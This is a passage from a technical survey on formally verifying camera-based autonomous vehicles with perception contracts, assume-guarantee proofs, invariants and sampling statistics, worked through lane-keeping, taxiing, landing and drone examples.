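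Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003), proves a result that seems to contradict this, but the two papers use "complete" differently. Maier considers rules with a side condition that blocks bad circular arguments, and calls a rule complete if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion do. A rule is compositional if no premise involves both components together and the side condition combines finitely many checks, each on at most one component. No circular rule can be sound, complete and compositional in these senses if the systems and properties under study include an infinite family in which every two members have the same conjunction, and that conjunction is also in the family. Sets of possible behaviours normally meet this condition once a system has at least two different observable states. The theorem does not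 apply to Namjoshi and Trefler's rule because that rule relies on helpers that somebody has to find.

In a perception proof, the set S and the contract M serve as the helpers. A failed check may mean only that the engineers chose the wrong set, as happened with the 0.2-metre strip.

### Motion without a next step

A real car moves continuously, so there is no next step for induction to use. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) shows that extra conditions are needed to argue instead from the first moment at which the car leaves S. That argument says that the error bound held until then, so the car had no way to leave.

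Their counterexample is a component whose output x starts at 0 and grows at the rate √w, where w is the input. If the input stays at 0, so does the output. Now connect the output to the input, so that

dx/dt = √x.

The output can stay at 0, but x = t²/4 is also a solution, since its rate of growth is t/2 = √(t²/4). On this path the output is positive at every time after 0, so there is no first moment at which the guarantee fails.

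Saoud and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways for a component to satisfy a contract:

- *Weak satisfaction*: if the inputs have met the assumptions up to time t, the state and the output have met the guarantees up to time t.
- *Strong satisfaction*: in addition, the output meets its guarantee at time 0 without any assumption about the other components, and whenever the inputs have met the assumptions up to time t, the output goes on meeting its guarantee for some further time δ > 0. The size of δ may depend on t and on the path taken.

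Weak satisfaction is enough when the connections contain no cycle. With cycles, their theorem has five conditions:

1. Every component satisfies its contract at least weakly.
2. The guarantees on the outputs that feed a component imply its assumptions about those inputs.
3. If an output has met its guarantee up to every time before t, it has met it up to t.
4. Every cycle contains at least one component that satisfies its contract strongly.
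5. If an outside input meets its assumption over some period from time 0, it also meets it over every shorter period from time 0.

Under these conditions, the whole system satisfies the combined contract. To prove this, let T be the limit of the times up to which all the output guarantees hold. By the third condition, they also hold at T. Strong satisfaction then implies that they hold for a short time after T, which contradicts the choice of T unless the run has ended.

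The theorem fails without the third condition. Suppose a component outputs its input unchanged, with the guarantee that the output stays strictly between −1 and 1. If the signals are continuous, an output inside this range stays inside for a little longer, so the component satisfies its contract strongly. When its output is fed back as its input, the only constraint is y = y, which any continuous path from 0 satisfies, including one that reaches 1 after a second. As the path nears 1, the extra time δ shrinks, and the steps of the argument never add up to a full second. For guarantees of the form "stay in this set", it is enough that the set includes its boundary and the output approaches each of its values without a jump. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses a stricter notion, uniform strong satisfaction, in which the same δ works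 at all times, so the steps cannot shrink.

Digital cameras help because a camera-based estimate stays the same until the next frame. In the square-root example, Saoud and colleagues restore strong satisfaction by similarly holding the output constant between sampling times, or by delaying it. But the car moves between frames, so the estimate's error relative to the car's present position can grow. If the car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second and frames are 0.05 seconds apart, it moves 0.025 metres between frames, which the error bound must include. For systems that mix smooth motion with sudden updates, *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) proves a similar theorem for feedback loops, which also requires strong satisfaction and a set of output guarantees that includes its boundary.

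A safety margin can also make the circular argument sound. Saoud and colleagues prove that if the output is continuous and starts within its guarantee, weak satisfaction of a contract implies strong satisfaction of the same contract with a slightly looser guarantee. Suppose the figures from the lane-keeping example applied to a continuously moving car. Engineers tested the camera up to 0.34 metres, and the car stays within 0.336 metres as long as the resulting error bound holds. The 4-millimetre gap is enough because the car needs some time to cross it, and the bound still holds during that time.

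The margin is unnecessary if the equations of motion are *Lipschitz*, meaning that a small change in the state or input changes the rate of motion by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Saoud and colleagues show that weak satisfaction is then enough for "stay in this set" contracts, even with cycles. The square root is not Lipschitz because it is infinitely steep at 0. Vehicle models usually are Lipschitz, but an estimate may jump when an object comes into view, so a proof about perception is safer with a margin.

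### When the estimate depends on earlier images

So far, each estimate has depended only on the current state and environment, but many perception modules also use earlier images. A filter may average successive estimates to reduce noise, and a recurrent neural network carries internal values from one image to the next. The order of events still supports the argument, because earlier images come from earlier states. However, the error at a given state no longer has a bound that is independent of the controller.

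Let the lane-keeping car's filter combine one fifth of its previous output with four fifths of the new measurement:

zₜ = 0.2zₜ₋₁ + 0.8(xₜ + eₜ).

Here e is the error of the network alone, and the controller steers by z. Suppose the network is perfect, so e = 0. If the car moves sideways at a steady v metres per step, the filter's output lags behind its position by 0.25v. A car that moves left at 0.2 metres per step passes the half-metre mark with an estimate of 0.45 metres. At 0.4 metres per step, the estimate at the same place is 0.4 metres. The estimate's error has doubled, although the position and the camera are the same. Engineers who recorded errors by position under a gentle controller would get figures that are too low for a controller that steers harder.

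The remedy, as with the juggling proof, is to add the missing variable to the state. If the state is the pair (x, z), where x is the car's offset and z is the filter's stored output, the next state depends only on the current state, the network's error and the disturbance. The closed-set theorem then applies to sets of these pairs.

Take the original controller, which removes half of the estimated offset, with a network error of up to 0.1 + 0.4|x| and a disturbance of up to 0.05 metres. While the car stays within r metres of the centre, a new measurement is at most 1.4r + 0.1 metres from zero. If the stored output starts within that range, it stays there, since the filter only averages. The largest offset after one step is then

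0.6r + 0.1(1.4r + 0.1) + 0.4(0.1 + 0.4r) + 0.05 = 0.9r + 0.1.

The smallest closed strip of this kind extends 1 metre on each side, compared with 1/3 metre for the car without a filter. This figure ignores the noise reduction that is the reason for having a filter. It is also pessimistic because it allows a car 1 metre to the left to have a stored output 1.5 metres to the right. The stored output can be that far right only if the car was 1 metre to the right one step earlier, and the steering would then have brought the car to about 0.25 metres right of the centre. A set that excludes such impossible pairs can give a narrower strip, but it is harder to describe and compute.

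Engineers can also keep the definition of the state unchanged and bound the error over histories. The rule for circular proofs lets the argument at step t use everything established at earlier steps, so it is enough for the error bound to hold after every sequence of states that has stayed in S. The tests must then use image sequences, including those from fast crossings that the controller used for testing never makes.

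The example was manageable because the network had no memory. The contract could cover the network's raw output, and the filter was a known formula that went into the calculation with the car's dynamics. A recurrent network can't be separated from its memory in this way. That memory may consist of hundreds of numbers, and no test can cover all their combinations with all positions of the car. A particle filter, such as the one on Li and colleagues' racing drone, follows known rules, but its memory is a cloud of candidate positions, which is also too large to cover state by state.

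## Deriving the tolerable perception error from a chosen safe set

In the proofs so far, engineers measure the perception error over a region and then calculate where the car can go. They can also start by choosing a set of safe states and then derive the error the car can tolerate. They first prove that the set is an inductive invariant when the controller always receives the true state. Then, for each state in the set, they find which wrong estimates would still keep the car in the set at the next step. The contract allows those estimates. A car that starts in the set therefore stays there as long as its perception meets the contract, and engineers need to check conformance only on the set.

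This order removes the circular dependence because the engineers fix the set before they examine the perception module. If the module conforms everywhere in the set, a car in the set receives an allowed estimate, and an allowed estimate keeps the car in the set. The engineers don't need to know which of those states the car visits. They do need to choose the set carefully, because a set that is too small tolerates no perception error, and one that is too large includes states where perception fails.

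### Tolerances for the lane-keeping car

With perfect perception, the lane-keeping car's next offset is at most 0.5|x| + 0.05, so every strip that extends at least 0.1 metres on each side of the centre is an invariant. With a perception error e, the car stays in the strip |x| ≤ r if

0.5|x − e| + 0.05 ≤ r, or |x − e| ≤ 2r − 0.1.

For a strip of 1 metre, a car at the centre can tolerate an error of up to 1.9 metres in either direction. A car 1 metre to the left can tolerate any error from −0.9 to 2.9 metres. A negative error makes this car seem closer to the centre than it is, so it steers too little. A positive error makes it steer too much, but the limit is larger because the car can overshoot across the whole width of the strip.

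If the engineers want a simple limit on the size of the error, they can use |e| ≤ 2r − 0.1 − |x|. This tolerance is smallest at the edge of the strip, where it equals r − 0.1, and the camera's error, which can reach 0.1 + 0.4|x|, is largest there. The edge therefore decides whether the camera conforms:

| Half-width of the strip | Tolerable error at the edge | Largest camera error at the edge |
|---|---|---|
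| 0.1 m | 0 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.18 m |
| 0.34 m | 0.24 m | 0.236 m |
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 0.5 m |

The smallest strip that passes extends 1/3 metre on each side, the same fixed point found earlier by working in the other direction. Wider strips pass with margin as long as the camera still detects the lane markings. If the camera loses the markings beyond 1 metre and the error there can reach 3 metres, a strip as wide as the lane fails, because the tolerable error just past 1 metre is only 2.9 metres.

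The tolerances depend on the controller. With the gentler controller, which removes a quarter of the estimated offset, the tolerable error at the edge falls to r − 0.2, so the 0.34-metre strip fails and the engineers need a strip of at least 0.5 metres. As before, the measurements remain valid if they cover the new strip and each estimate depends only on the current image.

### Sets of acceptable estimates for a lane detector

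The abstractions of Hsieh's group follow this order. LaneNet's output gives two numbers, the car's distance d from the lane centre and the difference ψ between its heading and the lane's, so the acceptable estimates form a region in a plane. Hsieh and colleagues use a disc. If z* is the true pair of numbers and the car's state lies in cell i, the contract allows

Rᵢ(z*) = { z : ‖z − (Aᵢz* + bᵢ)‖ ≤ rᵢ }.

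The line fitted to LaneNet's outputs gives Aᵢ and bᵢ, so the centre includes any consistent bias. The radius comes from the controller and the vehicle model. An optimiser searches all states in the cell and all possible estimates for the smallest distance from the centre at which an estimate would make the car break the invariant at the next step. The radius is that distance minus the optimiser's margin of error. If no estimate would make the car break the invariant, the contract allows every estimate.

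The invariant requires that the tracking error V(d, ψ) = √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, not grow from one step to the next. Hsieh and colleagues simulated an electric vehicle moving at 2.8 metres per second on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the states into 40, 80 or 160 cells and computed each complete contract in 5 to 23 minutes. They then added the contracts to the C code of the controller and the vehicle model, and verified with the program checker CBMC that the code preserves the invariant. This check matters because code can differ from the formulas it implements, for instance in how it avoids dividing by zero.

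No such proof is available for conformance. The number of test images gives 90% confidence that the true share of conforming estimates in a cell is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured share. Smaller cells raised the share, since a straight line fits LaneNet's behaviour better over a short range and a single bad state no longer reduces the radius for a large area. Testing only on two-lane roads also raised it. The share was low where the car was far from the centre and pointed further outwards and, more surprisingly, in the middle of the lane.

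The same pattern appeared in a small agricultural robot that drives between rows of crops. A different network, ResNet-18, estimates the robot's position and heading, and the images covered three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. The robot hits the plants if it strays 0.38 metres from the middle of the row. If it turns by more than 30 degrees, the network becomes so inaccurate that the robot may not recover. Conformance was again poor near these limits and where the robot was already on course.

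### Why the invariant must leave room for error

A car in the middle of its lane is in no danger, so the low share there is due more to the invariant than to LaneNet. Astorga and colleagues explain the problem using the example of a car that must always move towards the centre line. With perfect perception this is easy. But when the car is very close to the line, even an extremely accurate camera may place it on the wrong side. The controller then steers the car away from the line, which breaks the invariant even though the car is still safe.

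Suppose the one-dimensional car has no disturbance and its offset must never grow, so that 0.5|x − e| ≤ |x|. When the car is 1 metre to the left of centre, the error may be anything from −1 to 3 metres. At 1 centimetre to the left, it may be only −1 to 3 centimetres, and at the centre it must be zero. No real camera meets that contract. The requirement is much stronger than safety needs, because it makes every strip around the centre invariant, however narrow, when one invariant strip inside the lane would be enough.

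Hsieh and colleagues tested this explanation in 2021 by changing the tracking error. When the error measured only distance from the centre line, conformance was poor in a band along the line. When it combined distance and heading into a steering error, conformance was poor in a diagonal band through the states where the two cancel out. When the error was √(d² + ψ²), conformance was poor only in a spot around the centre. The area of poor conformance moved with the invariant, although LaneNet had not changed.

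The remedy is to let the tracking error grow while it is small. Astorga and colleagues require

V(next state) ≤ max(V(present state), ρ),

where ρ sets how much freedom the car has near the centre. For the one-dimensional car, again without the disturbance, ρ = 0.3 metres raises the tolerable error at the centre from zero to 0.6 metres. In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues also tried the simpler requirement that V stay below 1.27. The weak cells in the middle of the lane disappeared, while those where the car was far out and pointing outwards remained, and there the car really is unsafe.

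An invariant also has to fit inside the region that the images cover, and in both lane studies it does not. Their images come from cars within 1.2 metres of the lane's centre and within 15 degrees of its direction. A car at the corner of that region has a tracking error of 1.23. The invariant guarantees only that the error will not exceed 1.23 later, and a car in the middle of the lane pointing 70 degrees to one side satisfies that. A sensible controller with reasonable estimates is unlikely to turn the car that far, but the invariant alone does not rule it out. A complete proof needs either images from those headings or an invariant that stays within the 15 degrees.

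### Learning a contract from images

A disc is a crude shape for the set of acceptable estimates. Astorga and colleagues instead write the contract as a logical formula that relates the true values to the estimates, and they use a learning algorithm to find it. Their definition is also stricter, because a pair of true and estimated values satisfies the contract only if it preserves the invariant for all possible values of the quantities the camera does not estimate, such as the car's speed. In one of their images, the car is in the rightmost of three lanes but LaneNet detects only two, so the car keeps its heading instead of steering to the right. This breaks the invariant at higher speed but not at low speed. The contract therefore rejects the estimate at any speed, whereas a monitor that checked only the car's movements would not detect the error when the car is slow.

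Their Theorem 3.1 has three premises:

- The model of the environment can reproduce everything that the real environment does.
- With perfect perception, the controller and this model preserve an invariant that implies safety.
- In every reachable state, the real perception module satisfies the contract.

The real system is then safe by the same induction as for closed sets. At each step, an estimate that satisfies the contract leads to a command that preserves the invariant, and the model covers whatever the real environment does in response.

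As with Proposition 1, engineers can replace the premise about reachable states with the testable premise that perception satisfies the contract at every state in the invariant.

To find a contract, Astorga and colleagues let two programs work against each other:

1. They run the network on images with known true values and label each pair of true and estimated values by whether it preserves the invariant. The pairs that do are the positive examples.
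2. A learner builds a decision tree that accepts all the positive examples and rejects all the negative ones found so far.
3. A verifier, the optimisation program Gurobi, searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant.
4. If Gurobi finds one, it becomes a new negative example and the learner builds another tree. If there is none, the tree is the contract.

Because of rounding and approximated trigonometry, Gurobi sometimes reports a pair that the tree already rejects. A second solver, Z3, filters out these false alarms. When only false alarms remain, the tool accepts the tree, although Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly prove the tree correct.

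The trees are short enough to read. One applies to a car 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre that points slightly back towards it. If the distance error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the tree accepts any estimate whose heading error is below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). If the sum is larger, two other inequalities apply. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could write such rules by looking at the network's mistakes.

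The lane-keeping car experiment used 24,144 images and divided the states into 40 regions. Every image preserved the strict invariant in only 22 regions. Relaxing the invariant by setting ρ to 1 raised the number to 30. With the relaxed invariant and a constant speed, trees that used only the two errors gave a contract in all 30 of these and in 8 of the other 10. When the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, trees that used the true and estimated values separately gave a contract in all 40 regions.

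The contracts were then tested on 800 simulated 20-second drives to check whether each one accepted the estimates that preserved the invariant and rejected the others. With the relaxed invariant and constant speed, the contracts were right for 99.9% of estimates in the 30 safe regions and for 80% to 89% in the rest. The controller determined which states the car reached in these drives, so the results are good evidence about that controller and weaker evidence about others.

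The crop-row robot study used 7,733 images and 25 regions. In 14 of these regions, the safe ones, every image preserved the invariant. Trees that used true and estimated values separately gave a contract in all 25 regions, while trees that used only the two errors gave one in all 14 safe regions but only 4 of the other 11. In 400 runs of 10 seconds, the contracts classified every estimate in the safe regions correctly. The invariant is also better chosen here, because its tracking error gives more weight to both distance and heading. As a result, a robot that starts in an allowed state stays within 0.365 metres and 29.3 degrees, just inside the limits of 0.38 metres and 30 degrees. However, the training images cover only 0.228 metres and 15 degrees.

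On the lane-keeping task, Astorga and colleagues compared their trees with the earlier discs, using the relaxed invariant and constant speed:

| | Trees using the two errors | Trees using true and estimated values | Discs of Hsieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract, out of 40 | 38 | 33 | 40 |
| Average time per region | 94 s | 98 s | 5 s |
| Acceptable training estimates included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
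| Acceptable training estimates included, other regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |

The trees take longer to compute but reject far fewer harmless estimates. With either method, the contract is built to exclude estimates that break the invariant, so LaneNet does not conform in the ten regions where some images produce such estimates. Astorga and colleagues therefore describe the car with its present network as "evidently not safe". To prove the car safe, engineers would have to improve the network or the controller, or find an invariant that keeps the car out of those regions.

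### Assumptions derived without the network

The discs are centred on LaneNet's outputs, and the trees have to include the estimates that LaneNet got acceptably right. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes the *weakest assumption* without using the network. This is the least demanding condition on the estimates that still guarantees safety. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that a perception system satisfies the assumption if and only if the whole loop is safe with that system in it.

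Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an aircraft that taxis along a centre line using TaxiNet, a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The model divides the taxiway into left, middle and right, and the heading into left, straight and right. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. They first checked that the aircraft is safe with perfect perception, so that they could fix any controller faults before analysing the network's errors. Then they let the estimates take any value and worked backwards from the failures. If a command leads to a failure that no later estimate can prevent, the resulting assumption about the network rules out every estimate that would produce that command.

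Suppose the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and points to the right. Only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates, and the assumption allows all three. The network may place the aircraft in the middle if its heading estimate is correct, or report a straight heading if its position estimate is correct.

This approach also determines the states in which the network has to work. The assumption places no restriction on sequences of events that the controller and the aircraft cannot produce. In the coarse model, the aircraft can reach only seven of the nine combinations of position and heading while the estimates satisfy the assumption, so the assumption doesn't restrict the network's estimates in the other two. Engineers don't have to choose an invariant, because the calculation finds the reachable states along with the tolerable errors.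 However, the model must have finitely many states. With 101 intervals for the distance, it had 92,709 states and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. That is manageable for two quantities, but the calculation would grow quickly with more.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. They suggest using it as a monitor that checks the estimates during operation. Since the aircraft's true position is unknown during operation, they computed a second version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. This works in their model because the aircraft starts from a known position and every command moves it by a fixed amount, so the monitor can in effect calculate the true position from the commands. With wind or a slipping tyre, the commands would no longer determine the position.

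To estimate how often the monitor would have to step in, they measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images and calculated the probability that its estimates would violate the assumption during a journey. The monitored aircraft never left the safe states. But for both versions of the network they tried, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. A violation means that the monitor has to step in, not that there has been an accident. On a long enough journey this is almost certain to happen, so the system needs a safe way to stop or hand over control.

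### Convergence, and the conditions that allow it

An invariant ensures that a vehicle stays within a set, but a landing aircraft also has to approach its intended path. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the invariant with a *Lyapunov function* V, which measures how far the system is from its target and decreases until the system gets there. Conformance means the same as before. For a continuous-time system, correctness requires that V decrease at a rate of at least W(x) > 0 at every state x outside the target set, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

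A system that meets both conditions converges to the target set. If engineers have tested perception only in a limited region, the system still converges from starting states with V below some level, provided that every state below that level lies in the region. V can't rise while the system is in the region, so the system never leaves it.

The invariant-based methods keep the environment fixed and look for tolerable errors. Li and colleagues also let the environment vary, because a camera that fails in dim light may be good enough at noon. Their algorithm, DaReLPC, is related to their 2023 refinement procedure, DaRePC. DaReLPC samples states and environments, then fits a centre and a radius for the set of estimates at each state so that the sets contain a chosen share of the samples. CROWN, a program that bounds the outputs of neural networks and other functions, then checks whether V decreases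 everywhere outside the target. If V does not, the algorithm removes some environments, moving towards a nominal one such as full daylight, and fits a new contract. It returns a contract and the *operating design domain*, the range of conditions in which the contract holds.

They tested the algorithm on an aircraft that begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the runway at a height of 120 metres and must converge to within 3.6 metres of its reference path. They varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun in a simulator, and the light and snow in Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. The algorithm found a contract and an operating domain in both cases. The domains had irregular shapes that a simple rule such as "light above 0.6" would not have described.

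The mathematical definition requires conformance at every state, but the samples can only be used to estimate the share of states that conform. Under the sample-size formula, about 23,000 samples are needed for 99% confidence that the true share is within one percentage point of the measured one. The formula applies only to samples not used to fit the contract, but DaReLPC fits and evaluates the contract on the same samples, so the true share could be lower than the formula suggests. As with the lane detector, the share also depends on how the engineers chose the sample states.

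### Using a contract while the vehicle is moving

A moving vehicle has only the estimate, so it must infer which true states could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a small neural network to do this. The network takes an estimate and the vehicle's own state, and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true value with high probability. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because one as big as the room would always contain the true value without helping to locate it.

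In a test of the method, a quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and shut off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high. A motion-capture system tracked the quadcopter's position. Most of the error in the pad's estimated position came from poor synchronisation between the camera and the motion-capture system. If the ellipsoid fitted inside a box of the required size, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it flew closer, stopped at the ellipsoid's surface and measured again. It landed correctly in all 10 trials. The same procedure with a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which in effect treated the camera's measurements as accurate, failed in 9 of 10.

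The ellipsoids missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements with the camera settings used in training. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's image buffer from one frame to five, which made the images lag further behind, the figure rose to 11.05%. The probability applies to data like the training data, which came from flights along preset paths at various positions and speeds. The landing procedure uses the ellipsoids to choose its own path, so it may produce a different mixture of positions and speeds. Ten successful landings suggest that any difference was harmless in this case.

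Miao and colleagues use the *preimage* of a contract, the set of all states for which the contract would allow the estimate just received:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }.

If perception conforms to its contract, the true state is always in this set. The correction picks the riskiest state in the set that also lies in the invariant R, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. The paper's theorem guarantees that the car stays in R as long as perception conforms and any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

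The second condition is reasonable for braking, because braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a longer one. It is less reasonable for steering. A car at the left edge of its lane should steer right, but the same command is wrong for a car near the right edge, even if that car is slightly less at risk. Miao and colleagues calculate risk from how close the car is to a collision, to the edge of the lane and to a dangerous heading, and chose the weights by trial. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the correction to work, but the evidence that it does comes mainly from the experiments.

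They built the preimage from 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, collected in three hours of simulated driving under a safe controller, and trained a network that returns a range of possible states for each estimate. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 cruise-control scenarios, in which a car had to keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe with the real perception module. The correction kept 33 of the other 45 safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish than with perfect perception.

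Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 to imperfect conformance because, in their logs, the preimage sometimes did not contain the true state. On test data, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They note that any method that learns the preimage from data has this problem.

Each controller had 15 scenarios that were unsafe without the correction. The correction failed in 9 of them with the pure-pursuit controller, which steers towards a point ahead on the path, in 3 with the Stanley controller, which steers by heading and distance from the path, and in none with the third, a simple geometric controller. All three used the same perception module and the same preimage. The controllers may have taken the car to different states, with the preimage less reliable in some of them, or some controllers may have tolerated the same errors better. The published results do not distinguish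 between these explanations.

The correction itself also changes where the car goes. If k stands for the step that picks the riskiest state and h* for a perfect observer, the new loop is

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h*(k(h(xₜ, c))))).

The corrected closed loop differs from the one that produced the training data, even if the controller g is the same. The corrected car may brake earlier or steer harder, and so encounter views of the road that were rare in the three hours of recorded driving. This would not matter if engineers had established conformance over the whole of R, because the theorem would then guarantee that the corrected car stays in R. But with data from only one controller's runs, they have to find out which states the corrected loop reaches and check the preimage there as well.

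## Starting from a crude region and refining the contract

If engineers choose a safe set in advance and the camera fails somewhere inside it, they can only retrain the network or search for another set, and neither is easy for an aircraft with six coordinates. Li and colleagues instead start from a region so large that it should contain every state the vehicle will visit. They measure perception there and compute where the vehicle can go. If the result is not good enough, they narrow the range of starting positions and of light or weather conditions for which they claim safety. They call the procedure DaRePC, for data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts.

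### The steps of the procedure

Engineers supply the starting states X₀, the environments C, the requirement R and the crude region V. They also name a *nominal* environment, such as clear daylight, in which the system is safe from at least one starting state. Finally, they choose the share p of estimates that the contract should contain, a tolerance ε, and a small probability δ that the samples mislead them by more than ε. DaRePC then works as follows:

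1. Draw n pairs of a state from V and an environment from C, and run the perception module on each pair.
2. Fit a function M_c(x) to the estimates by regression. This is the centre of the contract's set at state x.
3. Compute how far each estimate lies from its centre, and fit a radius M_r(x) that is larger than a share p + ε of these distances. The contract M(x) is the ball with this centre and radius.
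4. Compute the states that the contract loop can reach from X₀ at each time step.
5. If the reachable set lies inside R at every step, accept. If the whole set lies outside R at some step, report the starting states and environments as a counterexample. If only part of it lies outside, split the starting states in two, remove some environments, fit a new contract and check both halves.

The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a share measured in a random sample is likely to be from the true share. With n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the true share is at least the measured share minus ε.

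The radius comes from *quantile regression*, which penalizes errors in the two directions differently. If p + ε is 0.91, a distance longer than the radius adds 0.91 to the loss per metre of difference, and a shorter one adds 0.09 per metre. The total loss is lowest when about 91% of the distances are shorter than the radius.

The lane-keeping car shows how the refinement works. Suppose its perception error is at most 0.1 + 0.4|x| in daylight, and dim light multiplies this bound by 1 + c, where the dimness c runs from 0 to 1. The car starts within 0.2 metres of the centre and must stay within 0.6 metres of it. V is the whole lane, 2 metres on each side of the centre.

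- With every dimness allowed, F(r) = 0.9r + 0.15. The reachable strip grows to 0.33, 0.447, 0.552 and 0.647 metres, so part of it leaves R at the fourth step.
- With c up to 0.5, F(r) = 0.8r + 0.125. The strip approaches 0.625 metres and leaves R at the thirteenth step.
- With c up to 0.25, F(r) = 0.75r + 0.1125. The strip never exceeds 0.45 metres, and the procedure accepts.

The measurements cover 2 metres on each side and the proof shows that the car stays within 0.45 metres, so a crude region can support a much stronger conclusion. V never changes. DaRePC compares the reachable set with R but not with V, so engineers still have to confirm that the set lies inside V. Leaving V crude does little harm when the radius varies with the state, but one regression formula has to fit the whole region, so bad estimates in a far corner can distort it near the vehicle's path.

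Once a group of starting states has passed, DaRePC does not recheck it under later contracts. The final contract covers that group only if the final contract's sets lie inside those of the contract under which the group passed. This is likely, because fewer environments produce a narrower range of estimates, but regression does not guarantee it.

### When the procedure must stop

Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always ends with either a contract or a counterexample, under these assumptions:

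- The perception module conforms to the contracts.
- As the environments narrow to the nominal one, M(x) closes in on the single estimate that the module produces there, at every state in V.
- As the starting states and the contract narrow, the computed reachable set closes in on a single path.
- The system satisfies or violates R *robustly*. Safe paths keep some distance from the boundary of R, and a path that violates R is at some moment a positive distance outside it.

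After enough rounds, each reachable set is a thin tube around one real path in the nominal environment. If the path is safe with some margin, the tube fits inside R. If the path leaves R with some margin, the whole tube is outside R at some moment. The theorem assumes robustness because a path that only touches the boundary could keep the procedure splitting forever.

The second assumption depends on the regression. In a single environment, a module without memory gives one estimate per state, and a flexible enough formula can reproduce those estimates. A simple formula leaves a gap between the estimates and the centre, and the radius stops shrinking. To test this, Li and colleagues took 80,000 samples from their landing aircraft and fitted contracts after zero, three and six reductions of the environments. Each contract lay inside the one before and still contained the nominal estimate.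 The conforming share rose from 85.9% to 87.5% and then 89.1%, while the number of remaining samples fell to 62,638. Six reductions are too few to establish a limit, but the contracts did shrink as the theorem requires.

The theorem sets no lower limit on how many environments remain after refinement, so the procedure still succeeds if its final contract covers almost nothing beyond the nominal lighting.

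### A landing aircraft and a racing drone

In the AutoLand case study, an aircraft flies the same 2.3-kilometre approach as in the DaReLPC tests. A network finds marked points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position, yaw and pitch. Speed is the sixth state variable. The aircraft must stay inside a sequence of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, or break off the landing. The environments vary in ambient brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2, and in the sun's angle relative to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

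In DroneRace, a quadcopter flies through a series of gates in a simulator that renders realistic images of a laboratory with varying fog and brightness. The state has 12 variables, and a particle filter estimates the position and yaw by comparing camera images with the views expected from many candidate positions.

| | AutoLand | DroneRace |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming share the contract should reach | 90% | 70% |
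| Samples | 40,000 | at least 5,756 |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Conforming share among the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Safe simulations in the remaining environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Of these, inside the computed reachable set | 29 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Conforming share in these simulations | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe simulations in the removed environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The environments that DaRePC kept in AutoLand form an irregular shape. It removed many with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch close to the nominal brightness of 1.0, where the sun angle was 0.25 to 0.4 radians and glare hid the runway markings. At the same sun angle but a brightness of 0.4 to 0.6, perception worked because the sun made up for the dim light.

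Two of the ten flights in the removed environments were safe. A worst-case calculation unavoidably rules out some safe flights. But DaRePC splits the starting states and removes environments in the same round, so it may remove environments that it could have kept with a finer split alone.

Li and colleagues also tried a larger set of starting states, with heights from 100 to 140 metres instead of 118 to 122. DaRePC returned a counterexample after splitting the starting states five times and reducing the environments eight times. All 30 simulations from that counterexample violated the requirement.

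The drone's particle filter builds each estimate on earlier ones, so its accuracy depends on the route, especially on sharp turns. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the drone's reference path. This gives realistic errors, but it no longer starts from a crude region, and the contract covers only a drone that reaches each state by roughly that path.

### From conforming estimates to conforming flights

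Proposition 1 requires the perception module to conform at every state the vehicle visits. The case studies measure the share of individual estimates that conform, and a share below 100% does not meet this requirement.

AutoLand's 30 simulated flights produced 30,000 observations, about 1,000 per flight, of which 29,590 conformed. That leaves 410 misses, or nearly 14 per flight on average. If misses were independent, the probability of a flight without one would be

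(29,590 / 30,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. For 95% of flights to be free of misses, 99.995% of observations would have to conform. Showing this with the confidence chosen for AutoLand would take about 135,000 fresh observations without a single miss.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, because successive images show nearly the same scene in the same light. All 410 could have occurred on one flight with bad glare, or they could have been spread over all 30 flights. The 98.6% figure is consistent with both cases, and only counting by flight can distinguish them.

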